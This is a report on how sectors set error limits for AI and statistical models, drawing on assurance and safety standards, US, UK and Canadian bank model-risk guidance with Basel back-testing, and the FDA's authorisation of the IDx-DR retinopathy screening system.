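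Suppliers object that selling one model to ten sectors could mean following ten sets of rules, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The usual reply is cross-recognition, in which one regulator accepts evidence prepared for another. A bank supervisor could accept the hospital regulator's file on where the training data came from and how the company controls new versions, then ask only for tests on bank documents. This would save a lot of work, but the performance tests would mostly have to stay separate, because good results on discharge letters are weak evidence that a model can handle loan contracts.

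Cross-recognition also requires regulators to agree on what the shared file contains. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes common structures for evidence, with each sector setting its own thresholds. That would address the suppliers' complaint, but it would require a general standard for everything except the thresholds.

### What sector rules predict

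If only people who know the work can define harm, sectors are likely to disagree about what counts as an error as well as how many errors to allow. If a hospital and a bank both used a model to summarise documents, one might count an omission as an error while the other ignored it. Or they might agree that something was an error but disagree about whether its seriousness depends on the benefit of using the model, or on whether someone can correct it later.

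The case for sector rules would be much weaker if every sector counted the same misses and false alarms and differed only in how many it allowed. A general standard could then define the errors and let each sector set its own limits. Different legal terms alone would not justify separate rules, because "substantial modification" and "significant change" may differ only because different people drafted the two laws. The difference would have to affect which outputs people count as wrong, or what they do about them.

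## The case for a common core with limits set by sector or by use

A middle view holds that people can check an AI system in much the same way anywhere, but only those who know the work can decide how good it has to be. Bisconti and Galisai propose one version, in which sectors share a structure for evidence and set their own thresholds. A clinic and a bank could both ask where a model's training data came from, test the model on fresh cases and have an outsider examine the results. They would differ only in the results they require.

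Accountants, quality managers and safety engineers have all tried this arrangement, so there is some evidence of how much different sectors can really share.

### An auditor who can examine almost anything

ISAE 3000, the standard behind the auditors' definition of assurance, covers subjects other than past financial statements. An auditor could use it to report on a factory's emissions, a hospital's waiting times or the clinic's chest-pain classifier. It contains no limit for any of them. Instead, the auditor has to establish before accepting the job that "suitable criteria" exist. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (2013), which issued the standard, lists five qualities of suitable criteria:

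- **relevance:** they help the report's intended users make decisions
- **completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions
- **reliability:** different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results
- **neutrality:** they are free from bias
- **understandability:** the users can understand the results

"The classifier misses no more than one in 100 messages that mention chest pain in any calendar month" could be a suitable criterion, but "the classifier performs well" is too vague. The F1 target in ISO/IEC 42001's example would probably fail on completeness, because a clinic would want to know how many patients were overlooked, and a score of 0.29 could mean none or 150.

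Criteria can come from a law, an expert body, a journal or the company itself. The auditor can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from recognised experts who followed a transparent process. Criteria written for a single job need more scrutiny, and the auditor can't use them if the resulting report would mislead its users. If there are no suitable criteria and nobody can supply any, the auditor must turn the job down unless the law requires the auditor to take it.

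This makes a general method somewhat effective against a missing limit, but less effective against a bad one. The developer's 60% miss rate is clear and measurable, so an auditor might well agree to check it. But the report's intended users must have access to the criteria, so a clinic would see the 60% and could buy something else. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't give the clinic that figure. Patients might not see it, because the criteria can be in a contract that only the developer and the clinic have read.

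### Cars, trains and aircraft

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers who follow it analyse the hazards, work out how reliable each protective function has to be, then design and test the system to match. The car industry adapted it as ISO 26262, the railways as EN 50128 and process plants as IEC 61511. According to *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018), sectors adopted some of IEC 61508's concepts unchanged and reworked others to fit their own practices.

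Aviation kept its own standards, including DO-178 for software. Medical devices also have their own software standard, IEC 62304, but EE World Online's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511 and ISO 26262* lists it as another adaptation of IEC 61508.

Sectors differ in how they grade failures as well as in the numerical limits they set. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, presented a comparison by engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and Alstom. One example is a car whose headlights fail at night on an unlit road. Car engineers consider how badly people could be hurt, how often anyone drives in those conditions, and whether the driver could stop somewhere safe. A pilot can't pull over, and aircraft engineers grade a failure by the severity of its consequences.

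The sectors' standards also differ on methods. For the most critical software, the rail standard highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove what a program will do, but the aviation standard doesn't recommend them even at its strictest level. Quéré and Baufreton leave open whether the strictest levels in aviation, cars and rail provide the same confidence, so a supplier can't simply convert one sector's grade into another's.

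A different problem is that a sector can write its own version of a general standard and still leave the limit to each company. ISO 9001, the general standard for managing quality, is an example. Its aerospace version, AS9100, keeps the ISO 9001 text and adds to it. The medical version, ISO 13485, started from ISO 9001 but became a separate standard and dropped the requirements on customer satisfaction. None of the three sets a maximum defect rate.

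### Where the limit goes in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular job in a particular place. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build one for a machine-learning component in any sector. The method was developed at the University of York, and its examples range from self-driving cars to cancer screening.

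Suppose the clinic decides that no more than one in 100 patients who report chest pain may wait overnight for a nurse. AMLAS doesn't produce this limit. It treats acceptable risk as an input from domain experts or regulation, and suggests comparing the new system with an existing one, looking at existing standards, or asking users and other people who know the setting. The argument then takes shape in five steps:

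1. The engineers describe the **context**: who writes to the clinic, when nurses are on duty, and what the classifier does with a message.
2. They work out how much of the limit the classifier has to meet by itself. If a receptionist catches nine misses in ten, the classifier can miss 10% of the chest-pain messages, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the receptionist comes to trust the flags and catches only half, 5% of the patients will wait overnight.
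3. They turn this into a **claim** about the model, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%. They add that it must hold for misspelled messages, short messages from the app and patients who describe the pain in unusual words.
4. They collect **evidence** that the data suits the clinic, that they trained the model properly, and that it meets the claim on test cases kept apart from development.
5. They install the classifier and test it together with everything around it.

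Engineers may have to return to an earlier stage because of results at a later one. The process also requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

The top-level claim is that the classifier meets its safety requirements in this clinic. Next to it, the engineers have to write down their assumption that those requirements are the right ones. That assumption has to be justified in the safety case for the whole system, so a careless developer could set the limit at 60% and build an otherwise flawless argument on it. But because the limit is written down as an assumption, a nurse or regulator can see it and challenge it.

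Producing the evidence also requires sector knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled the images used to judge a model. The model's measured errors fell by 30% when the specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. A 1% error limit is therefore ambiguous until the experts agree on how to decide the right answer.

### A financial edition of a general framework

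The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework now has a version for finance, released on 19 February 2026 according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. This version adapts the general framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection of financial services, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

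The general framework has three tiers: functions, categories and subcategories. The Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the financial version. The institute's *Response to Consultation* describes adding a fourth tier of control objectives, with sample controls and the evidence that examiners can expect.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) illustrates what the fourth tier adds. One subcategory of the general framework is that an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements for AI. The financial version specifies finding the laws and contracts that apply, building them into policies and operations, and continuing to check compliance as they change. It has 230 such objectives, each with five sample controls and four examples of evidence. KPMG helped develop the framework and sells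 services for applying it, but the framework still gives a bank substantial detail to work with.

KPMG describes the objectives as policies, processes or operational steps. They seem to cover how a bank controls errors but leave the bank to decide how many to accept, much as AS9100 does for an aerospace company. A sector version also has to be updated as its sector changes. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's sources, and US bank supervisors replaced that guidance two months after the framework's release.

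*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines another such version for critical infrastructure, which would have to cover industrial control systems as well as office software.

### One bank, two limits

Under the financial framework, the number of objectives depends on how far an institution has adopted AI. A bank in the first of four stages has 21 objectives to consider, and one in the last has all 230. This reasonably spares a small credit union a lot of work, but the stage describes the whole institution, and a single bank may use AI for very different jobs.

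A bank's model for choosing which customers receive a leaflet about a savings account has more in common with a publisher's model for selling subscriptions than with the model that helps calculate how much capital the bank needs to absorb losses. The bank wastes some postage if the leaflet model picks the wrong customers. If the capital model's estimate is too low, the bank may discover the error only in a recession, when it needs the money.

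Some supporters of the middle view therefore want to set limits by use. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) takes a similar approach. In it, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions in June. It suggests that institutions test and monitor each use in proportion to its risk and its materiality (how much it matters to the business), and that human oversight also depend on the use. The FSB calls the practices a menu and says it doesn't intend them as an international standard.

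AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, wanted the FSB to go further. For important or high-risk uses, it recommended a documented conclusion about each deployment, reached after people independent of the developers had challenged the thresholds. AIUC has a commercial interest in more assurance, but its proposal addresses a weakness of company-wide certificates.

Setting limits by use fits the definition of an error tolerance better than setting them by sector, because a tolerance is defined for a stated use. But it is hard to decide who should set them. A large bank may have hundreds of models, and no regulator will write a separate limit for each. If the bank sets all the limits, it is judging its own models, as the clinic's developer does under ISO/IEC 42001.

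Safety engineers in aviation have a partial solution, in which the sector defines a scale of assurance levels and the software's use determines which level applies. DO-178 has five levels, from E, which has no requirements, to A, for the most critical functions. An aircraft manufacturer can't choose level E for its flight controls to save money. A bank supervisor could similarly define a few classes of harm and the evidence each requires, without having to know every model. For CV-sorting software, a legislator or a general AI authority would have to define the scale, since there may be no sector regulator.

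### Is the core empty?

A sceptic could say that once the limits are gone, the common core amounts to little more than advice to be careful. The precedents suggest otherwise, though sectors have rewritten a good deal:

| Precedent | What stayed in common | What each sector or subject supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards for software | Hazard analysis, levels based on consequences, checks at each stage, independent verification at the highest levels | How to judge severity and likelihood, what receives a level, which methods to use |
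| ISO 9001 and its versions | Documented processes, internal audits, correction of problems | Extra duties for aerospace; a separate text for medical devices |
| ISAE 3000 | Evidence, tests for suitable criteria, a written conclusion | The criteria and the expertise to apply them |
| US AI framework and its financial version | Functions, categories and subcategories | 230 control objectives, with sample controls and evidence |

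Some of the common checks are useful even without an error limit. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). Anyone who checked whether the data resembled the patients would have found the problem without knowing what error rate doctors accept. The same check is just as useful for a bank's fraud model.

Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder of Siemens wanted to reduce costs by reusing safety analyses across industries. In *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021), they divided software safety assurance into eight steps and concluded that more than half are generic. Their own descriptions suggest about half, since two steps differ by sector and another two apply only in some sectors. Counting steps is also a crude measure of overlap, because verification and testing, one of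 the steps that differ, can be a large part of the work. They had not yet evaluated the process in different industries.

Sectors can follow the same steps and still disagree about what those steps mean. Zeller and colleagues note that all the standards grade failures by severity and likelihood, but that sectors set different limits on acceptable risk because they define severity and likelihood differently. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the middle view, in which each sector only has to set its own numerical limit. A sector also has to define the harm, choose how to test for it and decide whose judgement counts as correct.

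A common core would probably bring suppliers some savings, but less than they would like. Quéré and Baufreton don't expect companies to reuse whole systems across sectors on a large scale, though they do expect common tools, such as those for safety analysis.

Quéré and Baufreton also point out that most requirements in software safety standards relate only indirectly to safety. An examiner can confirm that somebody reviewed the software's requirements or that the tests ran every part of the code, but neither check measures how much the software contributes to accidents. Sectors can easily share such checks, partly because they don't depend on what the product does. Checks that measure harm more directly require more knowledge of the sector.

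The precedents also come mostly from work in which somebody has to approve a product or sign a report before others rely on it. That gives a sector an obvious point to apply its limit. The point is much less clear in publishing, where readers and editors find many errors only after publication.

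## Banking: the bank sets the limit and holds capital against error

A large bank uses models to decide who gets a loan, price bonds, spot fraud and work out how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Supervisors let the bank decide how wrong most of these models may be. The clearest exception is for models that estimate trading losses. Supervisors count these models' errors and make the bank hold more capital if there are too many.

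### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7. The agencies treated models as a source of risk because a bank can lose money when a model is faulty or when someone uses a good model for the wrong job. They told banks to keep a list of their models, have independent experts challenge them, validate them before use and review each one at least once a year.

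SR 11-7 was officially guidance, but banks had good reason to treat it as binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and the agency's handbook for examiners.

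The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains fewer duties than the earlier guidance. It states that it should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they rely on many complicated models or do business that community banks usually don't.

### How much a model matters

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that relies on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition didn't include the word "complex". SR 26-2 excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A program that estimates the probability that a purchase is fraudulent is therefore a model, but one that blocks a card after three wrong PINs is not.

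A bank judges each model on several properties. **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself and rises with its complexity, the number of important assumptions and problems with the data. **Exposure** is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by portfolio size. **Purpose** is what the model is for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank as riskier than others. Exposure and purpose together determine **materiality**, or how much the model matters to the bank.

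Suppose a bank uses a short formula to estimate losses on $40 billion of mortgages, and a neural network to choose which customers receive a leaflet about savings accounts. The neural network has the higher inherent risk, but the formula is far more material. The bank may only need to list the neural network, monitor it and notice if someone starts using it for something important. The mortgage formula needs much more thorough checks, even though it is simpler.

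The Federal Reserve points out that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misuses it. For example, the mortgage formula might work well for people who live in their homes but badly for landlords, who may stop paying sooner when prices fall.

SR 26-2 also recommends assessing models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If the mortgage formula, a bond-pricing model and a capital model all assume that house prices never fall by more than 10%, each may pass its own tests for years, but a larger fall could make all three fail in the same month. This is a serious weakness of setting a separate error limit for each model, and the guidance doesn't explain how to set a combined limit.

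### Challenge and validation

The most distinctive idea in bank guidance is "effective challenge", which SR 26-2 keeps from SR 11-7. It means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them honestly, and enough standing for managers to listen. An analyst who finds a flaw in a trading model won't achieve much if the head of trading can ignore the report or decides the analyst's bonus.

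The challengers may well be the bank's own employees. If so, their work is a first-party check in the international vocabulary for assurance, though a better one than developers checking their own model. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its departments. Some banks therefore don't have to set up a separate unit, but examiners may find independence harder to verify.

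Validation has three parts. Take a model that predicts how many of a bank's 10,000 small-business borrowers will default within a year:

1. To assess **conceptual soundness**, validators examine the design, assumptions and data. They might object that all the training data comes from years without a recession.
2. In **outcomes analysis**, they compare predictions with results. If the model predicted 200 defaults and 260 borrowers defaulted, they need to find out why.
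3. Through **ongoing monitoring**, they check whether the model still suits the business. If the bank has started lending to restaurants, a model trained on dentists and accountants may need rebuilding.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit its use or monitor it more closely until validation is finished.

The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The bank still has to understand the design and compare the outputs with its own results. It is harder to say how far the bank can rely on the supplier's tests of a general-purpose model.

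### A threshold without a number

SR 26-2 doesn't say whether 260 defaults are acceptable when the model predicted 200. It says that adjusting or rebuilding the model "may be warranted" if outcomes analysis reveals deviations outside the bank's "established performance thresholds". A bank that set its threshold at 10% above the prediction would have to look into anything over 220 defaults, while one that set it at 50% above could carry on until 300. Either threshold is compatible with the guidance, and so is keeping the model after defaults exceed it.

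Under SR 26-2, non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote allows supervisors to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. An examiner therefore can't object merely because a bank has no threshold for its default model, but can object if the lack of one is leading the bank to make unsafe loans.

This looks a lot like the position of the clinic's developer under ISO/IEC 42001, who can choose an error limit and then certify that the company follows its own process. But a bank pays for many of its own mistakes. If it underestimates defaults, it loses its own money first, so it has a good reason to set a sensible threshold. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on others. A bank loses little by wrongly refusing one reliable borrower, who may lose the chance to open a shop. Losses beyond the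 bank's capital fall on depositors, their insurer or the taxpayer.

### Bad loans and suspicious payments

Even within one bank, the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the task. Suppose a bank earns $500 on a $10,000 loan if the customer repays it, and loses $4,500 on average if the customer defaults. Under the expected-loss rule, the bank should refuse the loan when the probability of default is above 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10%. With a lower threshold, the bank would turn away too many profitable customers.

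Suppose investigating a suspicious payment costs $50 in analyst time, and missing a money launderer causes $50,000 of harm. The bank should then investigate any payment with more than about a 0.1% probability of laundering. For payments just above that threshold, analysts will investigate about 1,000 innocent ones for each guilty one, an error rate that would drive away a bank's customers if it applied to loan decisions.

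Banks accept many false alarms about money laundering. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, 19 institutions reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in a year. They sent the authorities about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, because one report can cover several alerts and a report doesn't prove a crime.

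Some errors are also easier for the bank to find than others. When a borrower defaults, the bank knows within months that its model was too optimistic, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When the bank screens for money laundering, analysts can dismiss a false alarm in an afternoon, but a missed case may never be discovered. Outcomes analysis therefore finds bad loans well but missed launderers poorly, which may be one reason banks tolerate so many alerts.

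Some alert systems may not be models under SR 26-2. The definition excludes rule-based software such as a program that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount, although that program can produce as many false alarms as a statistical model.

### Counting bad days

Trading is unusual because a bank gets a new result every working day. Its risk model estimates value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A model that achieves this has 99% coverage. If the VaR is $100 million and the bank loses $120 million, that day is an "exception". Back-testing compares past estimates with results in this way.

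The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* contains the international standard, which national authorities write into their own rules. Banks count exceptions over the last 12 months, or 250 trading days, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. A day with a missing figure also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

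A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, five to nine put it in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and ten or more put it in the red zone. This is a complete error tolerance because it specifies a kind of error, a set of cases, a period, a limit and a consequence.

A single exception isn't a mistake, however. An accurate model should have 2.5 of them a year on average, and one that never had any would probably be overestimating the risk. What supervisors want to detect is a model that has too many, and 250 days of evidence isn't much to go on. If the probability of an exception is p each day, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

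C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 1%. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are then 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. So an accurate model leaves the green zone about 10.8% of the time, through bad luck alone.

If the model's true coverage is only 97%, p is 3%, and the same five probabilities add up to about 12.8%. That is the chance that a model with three times as many exceptions as it should have will still look fine. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind this table:

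| True coverage | Average exceptions a year | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test usually catches very bad models but often misses mediocre ones. A model with twice the proper number of exceptions still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with even one exception, they would reject 91.9% of accurate models. If they rejected only models with seven or more, they would reject just 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore decided against a single threshold and included an amber zone, where the bank can explain its exceptions.

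Two other limitations matter more in a crisis. The calculation assumes that each day's result is independent of the others, but market turmoil tends to bring several bad days in a row. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, so with a VaR of $100 million, a loss of $101 million and a loss of $2 billion each count as one exception.

### What the extra capital pays for

Each exception beyond the fourth raises a multiplier on the capital that the bank's own model calls for. The last column assumes that the model's average figure is $1 billion and leaves out parts of the requirement that the multiplier doesn't affect:

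| Exceptions | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 | $1.50 billion |
| 5 | 1.70 | $1.70 billion |
| 6 | 1.76 | $1.76 billion |
| 7 | 1.83 | $1.83 billion |
| 8 | 1.88 | $1.88 billion |
| 9 | 1.92 | $1.92 billion |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $2.00 billion |

The increases are meant to offset the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage instead of 99%. If trading results follow a bell curve, the loss exceeded on one day in 100 is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on two days in 100. Multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives 1.70. The same arithmetic for ten exceptions, or 96% coverage, gives 1.99, almost exactly the multiplier in the red zone. The Committee also took into account that real markets produce more extreme losses than a bell curve predicts.

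A bank can keep using a somewhat inaccurate model if it holds enough capital to cover the inaccuracy, but only up to a point. In the red zone, the supervisor either raises the multiplier automatically or bans the model. Individual trading desks face a stricter rule. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% coverage, or more than 30 at 97.5%, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula instead of its own model.

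It makes sense that supervisors count errors in trading models and not in lending decisions. A bank whose trading model underestimates risk needs less capital and can make larger bets, so it can gain from a bad model, and the multiplier reduces that gain.

US banks have used an older scale, in which the multiplier runs from 3 for four or fewer exceptions to 4 for ten or more. It applies to a different measure of loss, so a US multiplier of 3 isn't twice as strict as a Basel multiplier of 1.50. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank uses the multiplier for its number of exceptions until the next quarter's results arrive, unless the Federal Reserve decides otherwise. The scale may soon change. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that the US agencies proposed new capital rules in March. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*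 (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board will vote on the final rules on 10 December.

### How JPMorgan halved its risk on paper

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, a JPMorgan office that invested the bank's spare deposits was over its VaR limit. It held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its traders thought the existing model overstated their risk, and at the end of the month the bank switched to a new one. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put it back under the limit.

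In its 2013 report on the losses, the bank's own task force described a mistake in the new model. To measure how much prices moved, a spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every measured movement. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or about 4.8%, when the correct answer is 10/105, or about 9.5%. The task force thought the mistake had probably lowered the VaR, but it couldn't say by how much.

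The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. A correct VaR figure would have kept the office over its limit and might have forced it to reduce the portfolio, although the model didn't cause the trades and even a correct one-day VaR wouldn't have predicted losses that built up over months. In May, the bank went back to the old model and raised its reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

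The bank's model reviewers knew that staff ran this model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review. The reviewers were expert enough to see the weakness but apparently lacked the standing to hold up the model until someone fixed it.

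Back-testing would have been slow to catch the error. If an accurate VaR suddenly halves and results follow a bell curve, losses should exceed it on about 12% of days, or about 30 days a year. That would put the model deep in the red zone by the end of the year, but the fifth exception would take about 41 trading days to arrive on average, and the office could have made its portfolio much bigger in that time.

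SR 26-2 excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model, and the mistake in this case was one wrong division in a spreadsheet. The guidance would still cover that division because it was part of a statistical model, but a bank that read the exclusion too broadly could easily leave such a step unchecked.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers machine-learning models such as fraud detectors, but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. If a language model summarises a company's accounts and a statistical model uses the summary to estimate the risk of default, the guidance covers only the statistical model, even though the summary could omit an important debt.

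The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it makes room for innovation. The opinion piece in American Banker agreed that the old rules suited language models badly, but objected to removing them without a replacement. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask banks and the public for information about AI "in the near future".

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use. This matters for smaller banks, most of which fall below the $30 billion mark.

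The most detailed federal answer so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners published on 4 November. It covers AI in general, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence". The OCC recommends classifying uses by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 would probably not count the rule-based agent as a model.

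The OCC's framework doesn't set an error limit either. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may set their thresholds according to the consequences of each use, how independently the system acts and how much its results vary. Monitoring may cover rare failures that could do serious harm as well as average performance. This makes sense because a chatbot that answers 99.9% of questions correctly could still occasionally send a customer's savings to a stranger. The framework creates no enforceable standards and doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

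In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her concern was broader than model errors, but it applies to them too, because a bank's own error threshold is weak protection if an examiner who finds it far too loose has to wait for an unsafe practice before objecting.

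### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors cover AI in their existing rules on models. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published *SS1/23* in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, which seems broad enough for a language model that writes summaries. *SS1/23* has no separate chapter on AI, but it tells banks to consider how explainable a model is and what happens when a model keeps updating itself.

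Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions went further in *Guideline E-23*, which it finalised in September 2025 and which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks and has no size threshold like the American $30 billion, although smaller institutions can use simpler controls.

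| | Generative AI | Main scope | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Excluded | Banks above $30 billion | Set by the bank |
| UK, SS1/23 | Apparently covered by a broad definition | Banks with approved capital models | Set by the bank |
| Canada, E-23 | Covered, as AI is in the definition | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Set by the institution |

A bank that operates in all three countries could use the same language model everywhere and accept the same number of bad summaries. In Canada, it will have to add the model to its list, rate the model's risk and arrange a review. In the United States, it could decide that the model needs none of this, and an examiner who disagreed would have to show that the decision was unsafe.

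## Medicine: error is weighed against clinical benefit for a stated use

A US bank can start using a new model without a regulator's approval, but a company that wants to sell a diagnostic system usually has to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the benefit to patients outweighs the harm from the system's errors. Benefit and harm both depend on the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the company offers and tests the system.

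IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first AI in any field of medicine authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

### What counts as an error

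According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, the system is intended to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have never had a retinopathy diagnosis. It works with one model of camera. A negative result for a patient with mild retinopathy is therefore correct.

The same is true if the patient has glaucoma, a different eye disease. In the company's trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system didn't flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of the disease. These don't count as misses, because IDx-DR isn't meant to find glaucoma. The researchers point out that there is good evidence for the value of finding retinopathy early, but not yet for glaucoma. The label also warns that patients need a separate glaucoma check. But a patient who hears that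 the eye test was negative may not realize that it didn't check for glaucoma.

The number of errors also depends on how experts establish the right answer. In the trial, three trained readers graded detailed photographs of each eye and decided by majority vote. Measured against their grades, the system's sensitivity was 87.2%. The sensitivity fell to 85.9% when the researchers also checked for disease with a scan that measures retinal thickness. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the readers had seen it in the photographs of only six.

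### An approval in numbers

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices in 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took their own, and the readers graded those without knowing the system's result. An outside firm kept the software locked so that the company couldn't alter it during the trial.

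For 819 patients, the researchers had both a grade and a result from the system. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 who didn't have it. The trial had deliberately recruited some patients with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have the disease. After a statistical correction for this, the results were:

| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
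|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Suppose a group of clinics screens 1,000 patients, and 10% of them have the disease:

| | Referred to an eye specialist | Not referred |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease (100) | 87 | 13 misses |
| Does not have it (900) | 84 false referrals | 816 |

Only about half of the 171 referred patients have the disease. The share was 73% in the trial because retinopathy was more common there, affecting about 24% of patients. In a clinic with healthier patients, a larger share of referrals will be false even if the system works equally well.

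Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals. The estimates did, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts below the 85% goal, so the true figure could be lower than that. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. To rule out a sensitivity below 85% with an observed rate of 87.2%, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease instead of 198. A clinic can therefore be confident that the system catches at least about 82% of cases, which is below the published goal.

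The count of misses also excludes 33 patients whose photographs the system rejected for poor quality, ten of whom had the disease. The label tells clinics to retest or refer such patients immediately. If a clinic forgets, patients with the disease may go untreated, and the system's reported sensitivity will not change.

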